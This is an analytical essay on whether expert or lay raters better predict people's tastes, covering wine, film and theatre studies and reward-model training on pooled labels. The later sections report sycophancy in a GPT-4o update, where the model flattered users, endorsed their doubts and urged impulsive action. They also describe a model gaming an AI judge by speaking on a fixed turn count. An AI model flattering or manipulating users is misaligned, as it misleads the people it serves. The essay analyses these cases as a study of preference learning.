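How well critics predict lay people's ratings depends on how closely each critic follows the standard that critics share, and on how closely that standard resembles the one lay people share. This is why critics can predict those ratings better than amateurs do for wine but not for films. The average correlations in the two studies allow a rough estimate of both factors. Wallisch gives the film figures for viewers and critics in *Predicting Movie Taste* (Creativity Post).

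| Average correlation | Bordeaux wines | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Between two critics | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Between two lay people | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Between a critic and a lay person | 0.36 | About the same as between two lay people |

Suppose each person's ratings combine the group's shared taste with individual taste and random variation. A typical member's correlation with the shared taste is then the square root of the average correlation between members, which is about 0.77 for the wine critics (√0.60) and 0.52 for the amateurs (√0.27). If the two groups' shared tastes were identical, a critic and an amateur would correlate at 0.77 × 0.52, or 0.40. The actual correlation is 0.36, which implies that the two shared tastes correlate at about 0.9.

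The same calculation gives about 0.8 for films. Film critics' shared taste therefore seems somewhat further from the public's than Bordeaux critics' is from amateurs', but the larger difference is that individual film critics follow their shared taste less closely. A Bordeaux critic predicts amateurs' ratings well mainly because he has roughly the same taste as they do, and his ratings reflect less personal preference and inconsistency.

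One critic predicts what an amateur will like better than another amateur does. This advantage shrinks when the organiser can average many people, because individual tastes and inconsistencies cancel out in a large group. Based on the wine correlations, the average of a very large crowd of amateurs would correlate with another amateur's ratings at about 0.52, compared with 0.46 for the average of a very large number of critics. A large enough crowd of amateurs should therefore be a better guide than any number of critics.

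In the study by Analytis and colleagues, the average amateur had rated less than 5% of the wines, so a typical wine had ratings from fewer than six of the 120 amateurs, compared with seven or eight of the 14 critics. When the researchers randomly removed critics' ratings until both groups had rated equally few wines, the correlations hardly changed, but they report this check only for the correlations. The critics' lead in prediction may therefore owe a good deal to how many wines they taste.

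Film sites do have large crowds of raters, and their average predicts a viewer's ratings better than critics' reviews do. Wallisch reports that the average rating on the Internet Movie Database, where anybody can vote, correlated with a viewer's ratings at 0.49, close to the 0.51 that the calculation gives for a very large crowd. For Rotten Tomatoes, which combines critics' reviews, the correlation was 0.33. The calculation gives about 0.42 for critics, so assuming two shared tastes is too simple for films. Rotten Tomatoes predicted critics' ratings better than viewers', at 0.55.

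*The Wisdom of the Few* (Amatriain, Lathia and colleagues, 2009) found a much smaller gap between critics and ordinary users as predictors of users' ratings. It predicted each Netflix user's ratings from those of critics with similar tastes, drawn from the 169 of 1,750 film critics who had rated at least 250 films. The usual method, which looks for similar raters among thousands of other users, was only slightly more accurate. But when shown lists of recommendations, people preferred the critics' lists. The two results are compatible because the predictions were tested on films that users had already chosen, whereas recommendations have to pick out films they haven't seen.

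Analytis and colleagues think that amateurs did better with films because films are cheap. Anyone with enough time can see hundreds, while fine Bordeaux is too expensive for most people to get much practice judging it. The number of ratings explains the result equally well. A researcher could test the two explanations by deleting Netflix ratings at random until a typical film had only six, then checking whether critics did better than amateurs.

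Practice does seem to matter among amateurs. In a public set of Vivino ratings, users who had rated more than 200 wines overall, and more than ten from the region and style in question, predicted other people's ratings more precisely than users in general. But these users also supply many of the ratings being predicted, so they may partly be predicting one another. Wallisch and Whritner also found a few "superpredictors", ordinary viewers who predicted other people's film ratings as well as the best crowd averages did. Among 3,000 people, some will do well by luck, so an organiser should test any superpredictors she finds on new films before relying on them.

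### What the wine ratings may be predicting

None of the Bordeaux ratings were blind. Critics usually taste the wines from the barrel and publish their scores well before anybody drinks the wine at home. An amateur who has read that a wine got 98 points may enjoy it more, or give it a higher rating than his enjoyment warrants. The critics' scores may therefore predict amateurs' ratings partly because they influenced them. Both groups could also see the name of the estate, and a famous name would push their ratings in the same direction even if neither group had read the other's.

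Price is another shared cue. In *The buyer's dilemma*, Gokcekus and Nottebaum (2011) compared drinkers' scores for 120 Bordeaux wines from 2005 with those of Robert Parker, the *Wine Spectator* and Stephen Tanzer. Of the three, Tanzer came closest to the drinkers, but the average price of a bottle correlated more closely with their scores. On this evidence, a buyer would learn more from the price than from a critic. Gokcekus and Nottebaum suggest that people who have paid £60 for a wine may also persuade themselves that they like it. *Of Wines and Reviews* (2018), however, reports that price doesn't bias the ratings of Vivino users. Only tests that hide or falsify the price can settle this, because more expensive wines may also taste better.

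The 120 amateurs in the study by Analytis and colleagues were not typical drinkers either, since each had rated more than 50 wines from a list of prominent Bordeaux. *Crowdsourcing the assessment of wine quality* (Kopsacheilis, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) used ratings from Vivino users in general for 371 red Bordeaux wines, with a median of 73 ratings per wine. If those users had resembled the 120 enthusiasts, averages of that many ratings should have correlated with a critic's scores at nearly 0.7. The average correlation was 0.40, although the critics agreed with one another almost as closely as in the earlier study. Enthusiasts may have absorbed the critics' standards, in which case critics would predict the taste of wedding guests less well than they predicted that of the 120.

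Kopsacheilis and colleagues offer a different reason for the gap, which is that critics judge how a young wine will taste when it has matured, while amateurs rate how it tastes when they drink it. In all 13 vintages, amateurs who drank the wine later tended to rate it higher. Critics who retasted wines in later years did not raise their scores on average, which suggests that they had already allowed for the improvement. A critic's score of 95 for a harsh two-year-old red may therefore be right about the mature wine but not help someone choosing a wine to serve next month.

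They also compared the ratings with the weather in the harvest year, an outside check that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Both groups gave higher ratings to wines from warmer growing seasons and lower ones to wines from years with a wet August. Weather and a time trend accounted for about 63% of the variation in critics' average scores for a given estate and 40% of the variation in amateurs'. This shows that both groups respond to something beyond the name of the estate, but they could read the vintage on the label and may have known its reputation. Warm weather also makes grapes riper, but these results don't show that riper grapes make better wine.

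An organiser could run a cleaner test by serving a varied set of wines blind to experts and to a random sample of the people she has to please, and asking everyone how much they enjoyed each one. She would use half the wines to find whose ratings best predict each person's, and the other half to test those predictions. If experts still predicted the lay people's ratings better than an equal number of lay people did, neither price nor reputation could explain the result.

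### Lasting reputation as a slower test

A prize jury makes a kind of prediction too, if we expect people to still value the winner in fifty years. Levinson also used lasting works as evidence that ideal critics know where to find rewards. In *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (2003), Victor Ginsburgh, one of the economists who studied the Brussels piano finals, found that winning an Oscar or the Booker Prize was associated with commercial success but poorly predicted which films and novels would last.

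A prize helps a work to last, because publishers keep prizewinning novels in print and teachers assign them. This should have made juries look like better predictors than they were, so their poor record is stronger evidence against them. But the losers in these comparisons were usually good enough to be nominated, and predicting how thirty good novels will rank is harder than separating them from bad ones. Juries may also disagree with one another. Dekker and Popik (2013) compared the films chosen by various award-giving organisations and dispute earlier findings that these juries largely agree.

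This test has the same weakness as Hume's test of time, since experts help to decide what lasts. In 1942 the Academy gave its award for best picture to *How Green Was My Valley* rather than *Citizen Kane*. Most people who cite this as a mistake rely on the later standing of *Citizen Kane*, which came first in every ten-yearly critics' poll by the magazine *Sight and Sound* from 1962 to 2002. The case therefore shows one group of experts disagreeing with another. It doesn't show what audiences would have preferred if nobody had told them that *Citizen Kane* was the greatest film ever made.

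The answer also depends on when someone checks. *Citizen Kane* did not make the top ten in the first poll, in 1952. *Vertigo* overtook it in 2012, and *Jeanne Dielman* overtook both in 2022. A judgment a juror made in 1942 could therefore look wrong in 1962 and still match the prevailing view in 2062.

### Crowds and experts as backers of plays

In *Wisdom or Madness?* (2016), Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda had theatre experts judge proposals for theatre projects that had sought money from the public on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The crowd and the experts mostly agreed on which to fund. Where they disagreed, the crowd had usually backed a project that the experts would have turned down. Mollick and Nanda then examined how the funded projects turned out, including whether they succeeded commercially and critically. Projects that only the crowd had wanted did about as well as those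 that both groups had wanted.

An arts council that relied only on such experts would apparently have missed some plays worth staging. The comparison can't show how many good plays the crowd missed, because Kickstarter projects that fall short of their target get no money, and most of them have no outcome to examine. The two groups of plays were also small, so their outcomes could look similar even if there were a real difference between them.

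The crowd also had an advantage, because many backers presumably meant to see the play. Someone who pledges $50 towards a production in her own town is partly predicting what she will enjoy herself, while the expert has to predict what other people will enjoy. Asking the experts which of the plays they would buy a ticket for would make the comparison fairer.

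## What a model learns from the pooled choices of experts and lay raters

Developers who train a language model to write can collect choices from both experts and lay people and fit one reward model to all of them. The share of the choices that comes from each group then determines whose taste counts, even if the developers pooled the choices to avoid deciding that.

The study in which trained writers and lay judges compared passages by people and by AI supplies figures for an example. When the AI models had only been prompted, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs and lay judges in 44.0%. Suppose developers pool labels from similar raters, and experts supply a share e of the labels. The proportion that favours the human passage is then

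p = 0.827e + 0.44(1 − e) = 0.44 + 0.387e

In the Bradley–Terry model, the human passage's score must exceed the AI passage's by ln(p/(1 − p)) to produce this proportion.

| Experts' share of the labels | Labels favouring the human passage | Human score minus AI score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.0% | −0.24 |
| 15.5% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 37.5% | 58.5% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 63.4% | 0.55 |
| 100% | 82.7% | 1.56 |

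The AI passage gets the higher score if experts supply less than about 15.5% of the labels, and the human passage does if they supply more. A language model trained on the scores learns to write more like the higher-scoring passage. A company with 10 experts among 100 equally busy raters would therefore train its model to write more like the AI passage, while a company with 20 would train its model to write more like the human one. This could happen without either company discussing what good writing is, since the number of experts may depend on who was available when the company was hiring.

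The 37.5% row describes the panels that Chakrabarty and Dhillon used, with three experts and five lay judges for each pair. They chose those numbers to compare the two groups, but anyone who pooled the eight labels would also be choosing a standard of quality that gives experts three votes out of eight.

The example is simplified, because the two percentages count pairs decided by majority vote, which exaggerates a group's leaning. If every expert had a 73.5% chance of choosing the human passage in every pair, a panel of three would choose it by majority 82.7% of the time. The same calculation for lay judges, in panels of five, gives each judge a 46.8% chance. With these individual figures, the scores change places when experts supply about 12% of the labels. Some pairs were presumably easier to judge than others, so the real figure for single labels is probably between 12% and 15.5%.

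A real reward model also receives only the text, not the writer's identity, so it has to learn which features of a passage predict that raters will choose it. If experts and lay raters both dislike stories that contradict themselves, the model can learn this from any mixture of the two groups. The mixture matters for features that one group likes and the other dislikes or ignores.

### Why steadier raters get more weight

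In the example, the experts lean against the AI passage by 32.7 percentage points from an even split, while the lay raters lean towards it by only 6. One expert label therefore offsets about five and a half lay labels, so twenty experts can outweigh eighty lay raters.

The experts have this influence because the lay judges were so divided. If the lay judges had chosen the AI passage 70% of the time, the experts would have needed to supply about 38% of the labels to reverse the result.

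Giving a group less influence seems sensible if its members are nearly guessing, but a split of 56 to 44 can also arise when they have firm preferences. Every lay rater may be almost indifferent and choose the AI passage slightly more often than not. Or 56 raters in every 100 may always strongly prefer the AI passage, while the other 44 always strongly prefer the human one. The pooled labels look the same in both cases, and the formula gives a difference of −0.24. That figure describes the indifferent raters well but doesn't describe any of the raters with settled tastes.

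Developers may also mistake a steady preference for a strong one. An expert who always finds one passage very slightly better might choose it 99 times in 100, which gives a difference in score of 4.6. A lay reader who cares much more about the difference, but often misreads because she is tired, might choose her favourite only 60 times in 100, which gives a difference in score of 0.41. If developers took these scores to measure strength of preference, they would conclude that the expert cared about eleven times as much.

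### Hidden groups and the Borda count

When there are only two outputs, pooling amounts to a vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyzed the case with more than two in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. A rater's expertise is hidden context if developers pool the labels without recording who gave them. The way a rater interpreted the question is also hidden context.

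Preference learning with hidden context provably ranks outputs by their Borda count when developers have plenty of labels, draw the pairs at random, and use a reward model flexible enough to give each output any score. An output's Borda count, named after a long-established voting rule, is the proportion of raters who choose it over another output, averaged across all the other outputs.

Developers adjust the scores until no small change would make the raters' choices more probable. At that point, the formula predicts as many wins for each output as it actually had, apart from a small correction that stops the scores from growing without limit. Because raising an output's score always raises its predicted wins, an output with more wins must have a higher score, whichever outputs it beat and whoever chose it.

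Suppose lay people supply 60% of the labels and experts 40%, and they rank three passages as follows.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people (60%) | B | A | C |
| Experts (40%) | A | C | B |

Passage A wins 40% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%. B wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. C never beats A and beats B 40% of the time, so it averages 20%. The reward model scores A highest, even though 60% of the raters prefer B to A.

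If developers had left out C, B would have beaten A by 60% to 40%. C is nobody's favourite, but including it changes whether A or B comes first. The standard a model learns therefore depends on which outputs the developers compared as well as which raters they hired.

Raters could exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the lay people pretended to prefer C to A, A's average would fall to 40% and B would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is known to reward such false reports. Paid annotators have little reason to make them, since they may never use the finished model, but people whose votes train a product they use every day have more to gain.

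The Borda count also ignores how much is at stake for each person. In an example from the same paper, a company asks high-school students what they want from a chatbot that helps with college admissions. Most of its customers are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money.

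Suppose 80% of students lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. The average student gains 1.2 points, but most students still choose the output without the information. If the 20% gained only 2 points, the average student would lose 0.4, yet every student would make the same choice. Developers who have only the choices can't tell these cases apart, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank outputs by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. They add that giving little weight to extreme preferences isn't always bad, since catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

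Preference learning ranks outputs by average benefit if each person's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every output. Ordinary variation in people's judgments may come close to meeting this condition. A split between experts and lay people doesn't meet it, because experts depart from the average in one direction for an idiosyncratic passage and in the other for a smooth one.

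Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on a real set of labels, in which raters had judged half the pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a dangerous answer. A reward model fitted only to the helpfulness labels scored the dangerous answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, and one fitted only to the harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time. A model fitted to the pooled labels did so 25.1% of the time, roughly halfway between the two. Its scores reflected a compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness that no rater had been asked to make.

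### Telling a preference from a mistake

An expert might object that a lay rater who prefers a passage full of clichés is mistaken, and that developers shouldn't train a model on mistakes. To act on this objection, developers would have to separate what raters want from the errors they make when choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two.

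The paper divides a person into a reward function, which describes what he wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all his biases. An observer sees only the actions. Whatever those actions are, any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces them. The proof is almost trivial, because one possible planner produces the same actions whatever the person wants.

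Suppose a lay judge regularly chooses smooth passages over idiosyncratic ones. At least four accounts fit his choices equally well.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Smooth prose | He picks the passage he wants |
| An individual voice | He fails to notice it and goes by smoothness |
| An individual voice | He recognises it and reliably picks the other passage |
| Neither | He has a habit of picking whatever is easier to finish |

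When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner together. A programmer can turn the first account into the third by reversing both what the judge wants and how he pursues it, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. Some absurd accounts are about as short as a bare description of the behaviour. A realistic account of a person's aims and all his biases is longer, so choosing the simplest account won't identify it. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first because it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language.

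More observations don't solve the problem either, since the argument applies even to an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. That includes what lay raters would choose after being taught to notice a narrator's voice. If they switch to the human passage, the lesson may have shown them something they already wanted, or it may have taught them to want what the teacher wants. Most of us prefer the first explanation because we assume that people choose more nearly what they want when they know more. I think that assumption is sensible, but the choices don't establish it.

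Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and compare their result to Hume's point that we can't work out what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. Anyone who calls lay raters mistaken or experts right is therefore using an outside standard, such as the conventions of a writing programme. An expert may want to be moved by a story but have learned to choose passages that other writers would admire, and we couldn't tell this from her labels.

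A fair reply is that nobody believes the third account in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves observe that people often agree about when someone is behaving irrationally, which suggests that people share some normative assumptions. But it is harder to decide by common sense between the first and second accounts, which are the ones that divide experts from lay people.

Researchers most often get around the problem by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what they want but make random errors, with fewer errors when the difference matters more. Developers rely on this assumption when they interpret a Bradley–Terry model's scores as what people want. The assumption works badly if the errors are systematic. If tired raters keep choosing the shorter passage to save time, a developer who assumes random errors will conclude that they value brevity.

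Other researchers assume particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who estimated people's preferences together with specific faults in planning, such as giving too much weight to the near future. A developer could similarly assume that raters are biased towards long answers and subtract the effect of length from the scores. This helps only if favoring length is a bias, and some readers may want the longer story.

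Another approach treats apparent errors as a sensible use of limited time and attention. On this view, a lay rater who skims is saving effort, which is one of the rater's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach would be extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also object to a version that explains human biases by the conditions in which we evolved, because it assumes that people want roughly whatever increases their evolutionary fitness.

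### What reward models have learned about writing and pictures

If a rater can choose correctly by spotting a factual error, a reward model can score well without learning anything about taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) therefore introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, ranging from poems to advertising copy. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs that differed greatly in length. Trained expert annotators scored each text for creative quality from 0 to 3, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

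Four standard reward models chose the experts' favourite 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Such models can reach 95% on a benchmark that tests for problems such as unsafe answers and factual errors. The researchers conclude that current methods mainly teach reward models to detect errors.

The four models behind this average differ widely. One chose the experts' favourite in 62.6% of the English pairs, far more often than guessing would explain. Another was built for mathematics, so its failure with poems is unsurprising. Its English results are also identical to those of a third, much larger model in seven of the eight genres, which suggests that somebody copied figures from one row to the other by mistake. Leaving out one of the two rows raises the average only to 53.5%, so the possible error doesn't affect the main finding.

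The researchers also tested three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. The abstract of *Beyond Correctness* gives their accuracy as 81.8%, but this is the best model's result on the English pairs. Across both languages, the three models' results range from 50.3% to 81.8% and average about 65%. Reasoning can't fully explain the best result, because general-purpose language models that reason at length did no better as judges than ordinary ones.

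A reward model that scores near 50% on pairs labeled by trained experts may still have learned consistent preferences from people whose tastes differ from the experts'. In the writing study, even the majority verdict of five lay judges often differed from the experts'. Researchers could test this explanation by asking lay people to judge the same pairs. If the standard reward models matched the lay labels well, developers would know that their models had learned preferences different from the experts'.

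People may also disagree too much for any single score to represent them. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason before answering, and the other from one without that training. The students' agreement was 0.070 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 55.2% of their votes went to the reasoning models.

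The researchers checked how long the students took and surveyed them afterwards, and concluded that their tastes differed. Each student judged each pair only once, so these checks can't fully separate taste from inconsistency. But one student preferred the reasoning model's story in about 37% of pairs and another in 80%. That difference is too large to be chance, so at least some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between the students.

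An AI judge gave a very different result, scoring the reasoning model's story higher in 98.3% of pairs. The researchers had set up the judge to match people's average ratings of an earlier set of stories, which it did moderately well. It scored each new story from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and the researchers counted the story with the higher average as its choice. The reasoning models led by only about 0.4 of a point on average, but they led in nearly every pair, and counting choices ignores the size of the lead. A developer who used this judge to train a model would not learn that readers were almost evenly split.

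The same problem arises with photographs. In *Correct for Whom?* (2023), Goree, Khoo and Crandall took a well-known set of photographs whose published aesthetic scores were averages of many people's ratings, and asked 165 new people which of two photographs they enjoyed more. The published scores correctly predicted between 28.75% and 57.5% of a person's answers, depending on the person. Because people could also decline to choose, guessing would be right about a third of the time. Age, gender and education didn't explain whose choices the scores predicted well.

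Goree and colleagues conclude that the scores represent some people's taste much better than others'. This may be true, but the range of accuracy across people is weak evidence for it. Each person's accuracy is based on only 80 pairs, and with 165 people, luck alone would produce a range of nearly 30 percentage points even if the scores fitted everyone equally well. Luck would also explain why no personal characteristic predicted the fit. A better test would have each person judge a second set of pairs, to see whether the scores fitted the same people badly again.

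Overall, the published scores correlated at only 0.27 with scores calculated from the new answers, while one model had reached 0.88 in predicting the published scores. A model could therefore do very well on the benchmark and still be poor at predicting what new people enjoy. Part of the gap is due to noise, since most photographs appeared in only about three of the new comparisons. Part may also come from the wording, because the original raters judged aesthetic quality and the new ones reported enjoyment.

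### How training magnifies a habit

A reward model with a slight bias can produce a language model with a severe one. Developers train the language model to produce outputs with high scores, and usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the simplest version of this training, the final odds of one kind of output over another are

final odds = original odds × exp(difference in score / β)

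where β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the model move further.

Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time, out of habit. The difference in score is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the model originally gave each kind of answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds that it flatters become exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4 to 1, so it flatters in 88% of its answers. If β is 0.02, it flatters in more than 99.9% of them, even though raters chose the plain answer 45% of the time.

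The same thing happens in the pooling example. Lay judges alone preferred the human passage 44% of the time, but with β at 0.1, a model that started with an even mixture would write in the human style only 8% of the time. In practice, developers may stop training well before it reaches these limits. They can also keep a mixture of styles by choosing a larger β, but the model will then also learn less of what raters want.

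The formula takes the scores as given, but training also leads the model to write text that no rater has seen. If raters slightly preferred the longer of two short answers, the reward model may keep raising its scores as answers get longer. Lambert warns that training too hard against the score turns such biases into habits of the model.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, followed this process in creative writing. They trained a large AI judge on pairs of stories from Reddit, a discussion site, to predict which story had received more votes. It was right for 79% of the pairs they had held back from training. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts, then used those judges to train models that write stories. The large judge rated these models at intervals.

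In one run, the writer's rating rose to 803 and later fell to 501 as training against the small judge continued. The ratings work like chess ratings, so on the usual scale a 300-point fall means that the large judge would prefer the earlier version's stories to those of the longer-trained version about 85% of the time.

Small judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the large judge more often about stories by people, but small judges that gave only a verdict produced higher-rated writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. A reasoning model's success on WritingPreferenceBench therefore doesn't show that it would train a better writer. Raychev and colleagues caution that they trained the two kinds of small judge by different methods, and that a follow-up with another AI judge was inconclusive. People didn't rate the final stories, so we don't know whether readers would have noticed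 the decline.

### What testers and users said about GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the update "overly flattering or agreeable". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

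The update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point from a flattering answer and the users' signal adds 2. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the users' signal 0.2, the flattering answer loses 0.4 points overall. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gains 0.2. As with the share of experts in the pooling example, a moderate change in the mixture reverses what the model learns. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, and says only that the changes may have contributed to the flattery.

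Before the release, a small number of users tried OpenAI's new model, and the results suggested that they liked it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it, and some said that it felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the model because of the users' response and the good results of its automated tests. The company later called this "the wrong call" and said that it should have paid more attention to the staff testers.

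The evidence from both experts and users was mixed, so this case doesn't simply show experts seeing what the public missed. According to OpenAI, the testers didn't explicitly report flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's changed tone and style. OpenAI also says user feedback was among the signals it was monitoring when it decided, two days after the full release, that the model wasn't behaving as it should. In a statement quoted in Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

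The testers and users also answered different questions. The testers knew OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages flattery, and judged the model partly against it. A user who pressed thumbs-up reported that she liked an answer at that moment. Her report could be accurate even if she wished a month later that the model had argued with her.

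## Choosing, instructing and weighting the raters

A developer is less likely to choose a standard by accident if she writes down four things before she recruits anybody.

1. What a rating reports. She should ask everyone the same narrow question, such as "Which story would you rather finish?", because raters interpret "Which is better?" in different ways.
2. Who will use the output, and who else will have to live with it.
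3. Which errors lay raters can't see but would mind if they did.
4. Which expert preferences the users don't share.

She can work out the last two with a small trial. Experts mark every fault they find in fifty sample stories, and she shows the marked passages to users. If users missed a contradiction between two scenes but want it fixed once they see it, she adds it to the list of errors. If they hear why an expert dislikes a familiar phrase and still don't mind it, she adds it to the list of expert preferences. Some users will agree with anything an expert tells them, so she should mix in harmless passages that no expert marked and count how many users object to those.

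Someone auditing a finished dataset has to reconstruct from its records the exact question raters were asked, each rater's training, the number of labels each rater supplied, and what the developers threw away. For example, in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three people annotate each of 350 items for a creative-writing test, and kept only the 207 on which the annotators agreed. This makes the labels more dependable, but a model can do well on the test without predicting any of the choices that divide readers.

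### What lay raters missed in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have long dealt with errors that some raters can't see. Somebody who reads only English can tell that an English translation is clumsy, but not that it leaves out a "not" from the original. Even people who know both languages may miss subtler mistakes. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a project covering 11 languages in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks than professional translators did, and the crowd workers corrected very little.

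Some well-known claims that machines translate as well as people nevertheless relied on such raters. At the 2019 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, crowd workers supplied about two-thirds of the judgements and machine-translation researchers the rest, according to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020).

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark and classify errors in Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translations from the 2020 machine translation competition. Crowd workers' ratings correlated only weakly with the professionals' assessments and produced a quite different ranking of the competing systems. The professionals' error marking also revealed a large gap in quality between human and machine translations, which the crowd ratings had not shown.

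But when professional translators used simpler rating methods, their ratings didn't show that gap either. The instructions mattered as well as the expertise, perhaps because a translator who has to mark each error reads more closely than one who gives an overall score.

Error marking by professionals then became a common standard for testing automatic measures of translation quality. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that 11 professional translators covered the same two language pairs for the 2022 competition. It puts agreement between two professionals at about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. That is better than simpler methods achieve, but the professionals still disagreed a lot.

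The translation results are a good reason to let experts look for errors. They are a much weaker reason to let experts decide which story people should enjoy, because a story, unlike a translation, has no original to compare it with.

### Using one group or dividing the work between the two

Using only experts makes sense when the users are experts themselves, or when the product has to meet a professional standard. The main practical objection is cost. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters choose between the stories in more than 4,000 pairs. They trained a reward model that matched screenwriters' choices 68% of the time on a separate test. Because professional labels were expensive, they added pairs labelled by several AI models, keeping only those on which all the models agreed.

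This may have changed the standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the AI models, had also judged each of the screenwriters' pairs twice, once with the stories in each order. It chose the screenwriters' favourite both times in only about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third. Requiring several models to agree should remove some bad labels, but it can't correct for a preference that the models share and screenwriters don't.

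Using only users' ratings is cheaper, and the developer doesn't have to guess what users want. But the people who volunteer ratings may not resemble other users. The French government runs a site where people compare AI models' answers in French, and it has published a ranking based on their votes since November 2025. Its developers warn in *compar:IA* (2026) that the ranking depends on who chooses to take part and what they ask. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues more broadly that vote-based rankings favour answers that seem helpful and do little to penalise false ones.

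Experts and general users appear to rank models differently on LMArena, the best-known site of this kind. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares its general ranking from December 2025 with one that includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 and Grok 4.1 scored 1465 on the general ranking, but they scored 1545 and 1440 on the expert ranking. A 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026), so general users would choose Opus over Grok about 49% of the time, and experts about 65%.

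The experts asked different questions, though, so this doesn't show that they have different taste. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points on the expert ranking, while the others lost 9, but this may only mean that hard questions need more reasoning. An auditor couldn't settle this from the vote data, which doesn't identify the voters and may include many votes from one person. LMArena could isolate the effect of expertise by showing both groups the same questions and answers.

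*What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk that draws on the same site's data, lists satisfying expert users among the things models still do badly. A ranking can't show this, because it only compares models with one another. Experts' votes that both answers were bad would be better evidence. The site's votes also affect people who never cast one, because Arena, as the site is now called, uses more than five million of them to decide which model should answer each user's question.

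A developer can let lay people choose between outputs and let experts veto those with defects. Suppose readers give a charming story 2 points, and experts would take off 1 because its plot contradicts itself. If the developer adds the scores, the story still beats a plain but consistent one that scores 0, and the model learns that charm makes up for contradictions. A veto removes the story however charming it is. This suits products whose users would mind an error but probably won't notice it. Experts may present their own preferences as defects, so the developer should limit the veto to the errors identified in her trial and require experts to point to the words at fault.

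Experts can also write criteria for other people, or an AI model, to apply. This makes the standard cheap to use and lets users see what it is. But people who write criteria tend to leave out what they take for granted. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes training an AI model to take part in group discussions and help them along. An AI judge applying the paper's first criteria barely agreed with human annotators (0.29 after correction for chance). Trained with this judge, the model learned to speak each time a fixed number of turns had passed, which no annotator had endorsed.

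The researchers then noticed that annotators considered the state of the discussion before deciding whether the model should have spoken. With revised criteria, the judge's agreement with the annotators' majority verdict rose to 0.70. The judge matched an individual annotator's vote 66% of the time, while two annotators matched each other only 47% of the time. A judge can match annotators more often than they match each other by staying close to the middle of the group's opinion, and the researchers describe theirs as a stand-in for the median annotator. Such criteria can still misrepresent anyone with unusual taste. A developer should also test revised criteria on new cases, since the criteria are likely to fit the cases that prompted the revision.

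Experts' reasons can be useful as well as their criteria. Wang and colleagues rewarded an AI judge only if it chose the same answer as human annotators, and rewarded it more if it gave the same reasons. In one example, o3 and o3-mini both chose the advertisement an expert had chosen. o3 pointed out that the other advertisement was too long and left out the product's name, whereas o3-mini praised the emojis. Training on reasons should help when the reasons identify faults that anyone can check. When the reasons concern taste, the model may learn only how experts justify their choices, because people often don't know why they prefer one text to another.

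### Separate models for groups and individuals

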